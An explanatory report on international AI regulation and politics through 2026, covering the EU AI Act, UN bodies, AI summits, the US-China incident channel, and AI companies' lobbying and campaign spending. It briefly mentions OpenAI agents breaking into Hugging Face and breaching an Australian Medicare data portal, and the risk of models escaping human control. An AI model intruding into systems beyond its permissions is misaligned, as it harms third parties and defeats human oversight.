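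The committee listed ten gaps. Ministers had not defined which risks were acceptable, and had no power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. Developers had no duty to report incidents. The list also covered training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Besides rules for these gaps, the MPs suggested a general duty on developers to prevent harm, so that Parliament would not have to predict every danger. They acknowledged that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

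### The European Union's AI Act

On the day he met Sunak, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. He objected that ChatGPT and GPT-4 might count as "high-risk" systems, which would subject them to heavy obligations. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after the threat, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

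#### What OpenAI had asked for in private

In June 2023 *TIME* published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes, and opposed an amendment that could have put general-purpose models in the high-risk category by default. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them that way, though it added some duties for their makers. An adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told *TIME* that OpenAI "got what they asked for".

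*TIME* accurately described this as lobbying to water down the law, but the documents are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they may seem. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate to require licences. Its argument was also respectable, since IBM publicly made much the same one to the Senate.

Altman's threat in London is harder to excuse because he made it a week after asking senators to license powerful models, and it concerned a law that was close to passing. His defence would be that OpenAI wanted strict rules only for future systems. By that reasoning, any government that imposed a burdensome duty on OpenAI in 2023 would have been going too far.

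#### From the extinction statement to a law

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement on extinction to the European Parliament. She used it to argue for guardrails, a common international approach and a global panel of experts. In the same speech she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers.

The two aims came into conflict within weeks. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. In December, negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk".

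The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It then has four main duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include loss of control and help with weapons
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
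- protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and attack

The Commission can run its own tests, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine for a general-purpose model's developer is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The EU's 2024 legislation includes something close to the blocking power that Amodei asked Congress for in June 2026.

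#### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act says little about how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that follow it can more easily prove that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI later used the same four in the framework it is accused of breaking in California. Signatories must normally bring in outside evaluators, and must report some incidents within days.

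| Company | Response to the code |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all of it |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Refused, citing legal uncertainty and duties beyond the Act |

Elon Musk's selective signature fits his public position rather well. Meta's refusal fits its position too, and does not exempt it from the Act.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, governments and the Parliament agreed to postpone the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, but they did not postpone the frontier duties.

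Even if fully enforced, the Act would have been an imperfect answer to the July attack. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably did not cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype. It also does not limit the pace of development. In France, Puel noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (2026) that Amodei had argued in January that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on. Puel called Anthropic's September commitments the first that any laboratory had made alone, but modest.

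### The United Nations

On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the alarm bells over AI were deafening, and "loudest from the developers who designed it". He was favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea OpenAI had suggested three weeks earlier, but noted that only member states could create one.

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the members that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone and needed to be able to test systems themselves. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of a possible risk of human extinction. China's ambassador did not want the technology to become a "runaway wild horse". Russia, one of the five permanent members that can veto the Council's decisions,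 doubted that the Council should be discussing AI.

Guterres then appointed an advisory body, which reported in September 2024 and did not recommend an agency for the time being. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two weaker institutions, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel summarises research but may not tell countries what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026.

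The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country's reactors because that country has signed an agreement to admit inspectors. The AI panel has no inspectors, and no country has agreed to admit any. Inspecting AI would also be harder, because a model's weights are a file, which is much easier to copy than enriched uranium.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley gradually paid less attention to catastrophic risk, but the companies made their most specific promise at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

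That comes close to a conditional pause, but each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Several had not published a framework by the next summit, which was the deadline.

France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris an "action" summit and used it to attract investment. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which said little about the dangers named at Bletchley. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason, saying the text did not adequately address national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance.

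Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He expected that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would amount to a new country of highly intelligent people, and he thought governments were moving too slowly for that. He wanted the next summit to deal with security risks and economic disruption, and to make sure that democracies stayed ahead. He also wanted governments to check that companies were keeping the promises they had made in Seoul. This was a fair complaint and not an easy one to make, because the French government was courting AI companies and the new American administration had just made clear what it wanted to hear.

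India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026 and focused it on access, skills and development. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration required very little of them, which made agreement easier. The companies' new commitments concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. Those are sensible priorities for a country of 1.4 billion people with dozens of major languages, but they would not reduce the risk of a model escaping human control.

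Altman told the summit that the world urgently needed safeguards and might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nine months earlier, he had told the US Senate that requiring prior approval would be disastrous. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) took the view that attempts at an international regime, like domestic regulation, had mostly stalled by September 2026. He thought the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation had suddenly reopened both.

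### China

No American developer has much influence in Beijing, so their requests about China have gone to Washington.

Chinese officials have talked for years about losing control of AI. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 demands that AI always remain under human control, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses systems that escape human control. Unlike the United States, China has also required companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Officials use these requirements mainly to control what the chatbots say.

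#### The reply to Amodei

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on a Saturday. The next day *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and asked all parties to promote AI "for good and for all" (People's Daily Online's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

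They could point to the essay's warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and to its call for continued limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. The essay came days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale, an accusation China's Commerce Ministry denied. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society on what she saw as an obvious question from Beijing's side: if America wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

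A numerical example makes Lee's question more pressing. Suppose China is nine months behind at the present pace, and both countries agree to progress at half speed. China would then need 18 months to reach America's current level, so an equal slowdown would double the American lead in calendar time. The chip controls would make that lead harder to close. China would sign only if it feared runaway AI a good deal or got something in return.

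Amodei can reply that he offers China the same protection from disaster as everyone else, and that without the controls democracies could not risk slowing down at all. Both points may be true, but they are stronger reasons for an American to want the bargain than for Xi.

Some Chinese officials do seem worried about AI. ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks. According to Kahn's newsletter, the minister warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it includes the security of the Party's hold on power. A Chinese promise to make AI safe may therefore include controls on speech that Amodei would never accept.

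#### The incident channel

Two weeks after Guo's reply, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. This was a much smaller step than pacing. Negotiators had already discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges candid and constructive.

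Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel beforehand. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but that nobody has said which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

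The United States and China may not agree on what to call the subject. The White House announced that both leaders would say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but *Urgent* (2026), an English-language report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence".

The channel could still be very useful if agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Officials in Beijing might well take the intrusion for an attack by the US government, and an early call could stop them from retaliating. But US officials can only pass on what they know, and no federal law requires developers to report such incidents. The channel would work best if both countries required developers to report them.

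Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it might threaten humanity (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)). Kratsios welcomed the US-China dialogue on AI but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

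At the summit, the two countries also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these arrangements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relations (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Amodei applauded the hotline in a footnote in November.

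### Whether governments without a leading developer were more receptive

The record up to December 2026 is mixed on whether governments with no frontier developer take developers' warnings of existential risk more seriously than other governments do. One might expect them to, because they have less to lose from strict rules.

| Government | Leading developers at home | National or EU-wide duties on frontier models |
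|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of them | None |
| China | Several, close behind | Registration before public release, mainly to control content |
| European Union | None at the frontier, though Mistral is ambitious | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, with large fines |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | None |
| India | None at the frontier | None |
| Australia | None | None |

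The European Union fits the theory best. Its internal dispute also fits, since France and Germany tried to weaken the AI Act once they had developers of their own to protect. But Italy joined them without having a comparable company, and the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the executives' warnings became common. Those warnings influenced the Act's provisions on systemic risk more than the decision to legislate.

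California fits the theory least well. It passed the first American law on frontier AI even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

In December 2025 the Australian government set aside a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely mostly on existing laws and a new safety institute. It became much more interested in regulation after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not find out about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that tighter rules were on the way.

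Market size probably explains more than the absence of a developer. Altman threatened to leave the European Union but withdrew the threat within two days, because few technology companies can afford to give up so many rich customers. A smaller country that made the same demands might get the newest models late or not at all. It is also less likely to see them before release, which is the one privilege Britain's institute has and could lose.

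Smaller countries can get round this by acting together. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Narayan says the prime minister will make AI central to it. *Guardrails for growth* was written by MPs who are collecting evidence on a global safety convention for the same year. The United States, also a G20 member, has asked the group not to govern AI.

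## Lobbying, campaign money and financial interest

American companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying federal officials, and most political committees must name their donors. Anyone can use these records to compare what AI executives ask for in public with what they and their companies pay for, although the records have some large gaps.

### Federal lobbying

In 2023, the year Sam Altman and Dario Amodei first testified to the Senate, OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying and Anthropic about $280,000, according to the tracker PowerMap (2026). Both have increased their spending quickly since then, but older technology companies still spend much more.

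| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $14.8 million | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.3 million | $10.1 million | about $5 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | just under $3 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |

Most of the figures for the larger companies come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Raw Story and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* gives the group's 2025 totals. The half-year figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Counts of Alphabet's spending differ by millions of dollars, probably because some leave out subsidiaries.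 *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts it at $13.1 million for 2025.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives the later figure as $1.56 million. Spending more than quadrupled by either figure, but early 2025 was a low starting point. Anthropic spent about $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Quartz (2026), or roughly $775,000 a quarter, so its spending in the first quarter of 2026 was about twice the 2025 average.

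Some of the increase probably had little to do with existential risk. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon in the first quarter of 2026, and its filing lists defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" alongside export controls and national security. In the second quarter it also lobbied on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Early in the year, OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety and copyright, among many other issues, and Microsoft lobbied on tax, trade and AI in education.

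*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter and that the AI laboratories lobbied on antitrust law. The antitrust lobbying is consistent with Amodei's public request in September for an antitrust waiver.

The disclosure form covers topics and bill numbers, but not the company's position on a bill or the amount it spent on each one. A filing that named the FRONTIER Act would look the same whether the company wanted Congress to pass the bill, weaken it or drop it. Evidence of positions has to come from other sources. For example, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that Meta tried to insert legal immunity for its industry into the Kids Online Safety Act. Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October, likewise revealed more about what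 the company wanted than its lobbying reports could.

### Leading the Future

Campaign spending in 2026 was much larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying budgets. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

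Leading the Future, the largest campaign funding network focused on AI, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. It has one arm for each party. Its approach copies that of the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which used a very large fund to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones in 2024.

*Leading the Future*, a profile in the writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker of political money, reports that the group raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million directly on 50 races. About 93 per cent of the money raised came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The tracker's itemised entries show that these were personal gifts, although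 its list of related companies credits them to the donors' firms. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to President Trump's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

Leading the Future has announced more money than its election filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates claimed to have raised over $140 million. Leading the Future's (2026) filing for its first four and a half months shows $50.3 million. Part of the difference may be pledges, or money held by its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

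Some of the spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

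The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Most of its money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which can keep its donors secret. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026 and another $20 million in late July. Earle calls the recipient a super PAC, but Anthropic stipulated that the group could not use the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

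The condition probably has a limited effect. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By the end of September, it had passed about $24 million to three super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It could have paid all of that from other donors' gifts and spent Anthropic's on policy work and issue advertising. Anthropic would then have kept its promise, but its gift would have freed other donors' money for campaigns.

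The public does not know who gave most of the other $60 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that such secrecy is a bigger problem when a nonprofit funds super PACs, because super PACs must otherwise name their donors. The criticism is especially awkward for Public First because it asks AI companies to be more transparent.

Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's bipartisan super PAC, and four other Anthropic employees gave about $2.1 million. These donations make up almost two-thirds of the $4.9 million it had raised by the end of September. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the super PAC more than $2 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so some OpenAI employees were funding the side opposed to their president's.

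Transformer counts $18.5 million in spending on races by the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) reports $7.9 million by the Republican arm. Together the two spent $26 million, about 70 per cent as much as Leading the Future. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), therefore exaggerated when he said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

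### Alex Bores and the November results

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, ran in the June Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat. According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Spending by all outside groups exceeded $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

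Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had kept a prominent opponent out of Congress, but the seat would probably go to someone with similar views. The group may also have warned other state legislators that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars of advertising against them. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny.

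The networks became much more cautious after that. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where the money could please a likely winner but hardly change the result. The table shows how some of the closer races ended.

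| Race | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |

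In South Carolina, the winner, Annie Andrews, attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, Leading the Future and Public First backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future's candidate won, even though Public First spent more than three times as much.

Public First called the November results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but the candidate it spent the most on had lost in June. The results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI laws, because it was a good year for Democrats and most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million for the next campaign.

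### Meta's committees

In 2025 Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" of company money to its own super PACs, according to Issue One (2025). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, puts two of the commitments at $45 million and $20 million and records spending on state races in Texas and Illinois. State legislatures have passed most of the AI laws that Meta would have to obey.

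The industry can also gain influence outside elections and lobbying. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for Trump's White House ballroom, and the lobbying totals don't include those pledges. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen all joined the president's AI advisory council.

### Anthropic's shares and OpenAI's decision to wait

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, seven weeks after Amodei signed the White House Accord. Its amended listing document reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company had also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing power.

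At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion:

895.4 ÷ (16.956 × 4) ≈ 13.2

The payments Anthropic has promised to make give it a strong reason to avoid any slowdown that would hold back its sales, although they are due over many years and its revenue has been growing very fast.

Slowing AI development might not hurt Anthropic financially if every developer had to do it. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, which would stay competitive for longer, and might spend less on training new ones. If it alone delayed for long, it would lose customers, so it has a financial interest in the industry-wide rule that Amodei has asked for.

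The warnings in a prospectus may not reflect the company's real view of regulation and slowdowns. American law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks before it sells them shares, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers therefore have good reason to mention new laws, investigations and delays whatever the executives believe. The size of Anthropic's financial commitments is more informative, because the company has to pay them.

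Altman said he was not listing OpenAI in 2026 because the company had too much safety work to do. By not listing, OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money and make it easier for staff and investors to sell their shares, but it also avoided publishing detailed accounts and having its share price fall whenever it delayed a model. Outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

### Whether warnings changed what the companies are worth

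If warnings of catastrophe work as advertising, they should attract customers or investors. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $7 billion in October 2025 to $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the same period, Amodei issued his most alarming warnings and the government twice restricted the company's business. The warnings evidently did not stop this growth and may have contributed to it, but better models are enough to explain it.

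Share prices offer a more direct test in principle. Economists compare how much a share moved on the day of an announcement with how much they would expect it to move given the market as a whole. The method needs several announcements, on days without other important news about the company. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the training delay. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but the rise coincided with the encryption rumours, so nobody could say how much of it was due to the delay.

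The other companies provide even less evidence. OpenAI has no public share price. Google, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from older businesses, which makes it hard to detect the effect of an AI warning on their shares.

### Public requests and funded positions

The gap between public statements and political spending is widest at OpenAI. The company welcomed the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it, but six months later Leading the Future, a network to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given millions, spent heavily to defeat the law's author. The network's aims match OpenAI's 2025 request for Congress to override state rules, but they fit poorly with the company's support for the Illinois law and its request for a stronger one in California. Brockman is entitled to his own politics, but he co-founded OpenAI and signed the White House Accord on its behalf, so legislators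 may reasonably ask whether his spending or the company's statements better represent what it wants.

Anthropic's political spending matches its requests for oversight more closely, though rules it helps write could also favour it over competitors. Its October draft bill was weaker than what Amodei was publicly asking for.

| Company | Public position | What the company funded | Personal gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
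| OpenAI | Pacing, a stronger SB 53 and federal leadership | Lobbying on copyright, cybersecurity and infrastructure | The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future; some staff gave to Public First |
| Anthropic | Binding tests, power to block models and a limit on pace | Lobbying on safety standards, export controls and procurement; $40 million to Public First Action | Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and staff gave more |
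| Google | Federal rules for particular uses, overriding state laws on frontier models; Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's plan | Lobbying on children's safety, copyright and chips | A DeepMind employee gave $250,000 to Public First |
| Meta | Companies should take responsibility for their own products | The most lobbying of the five; its own super PACs | One employee gave $100,000 to Public First's two party arms |
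| Microsoft | Backed licensing in 2023, warned against prior approval in 2025 | Lobbying on tax, trade, copyright and education | None among the largest gifts to either network |
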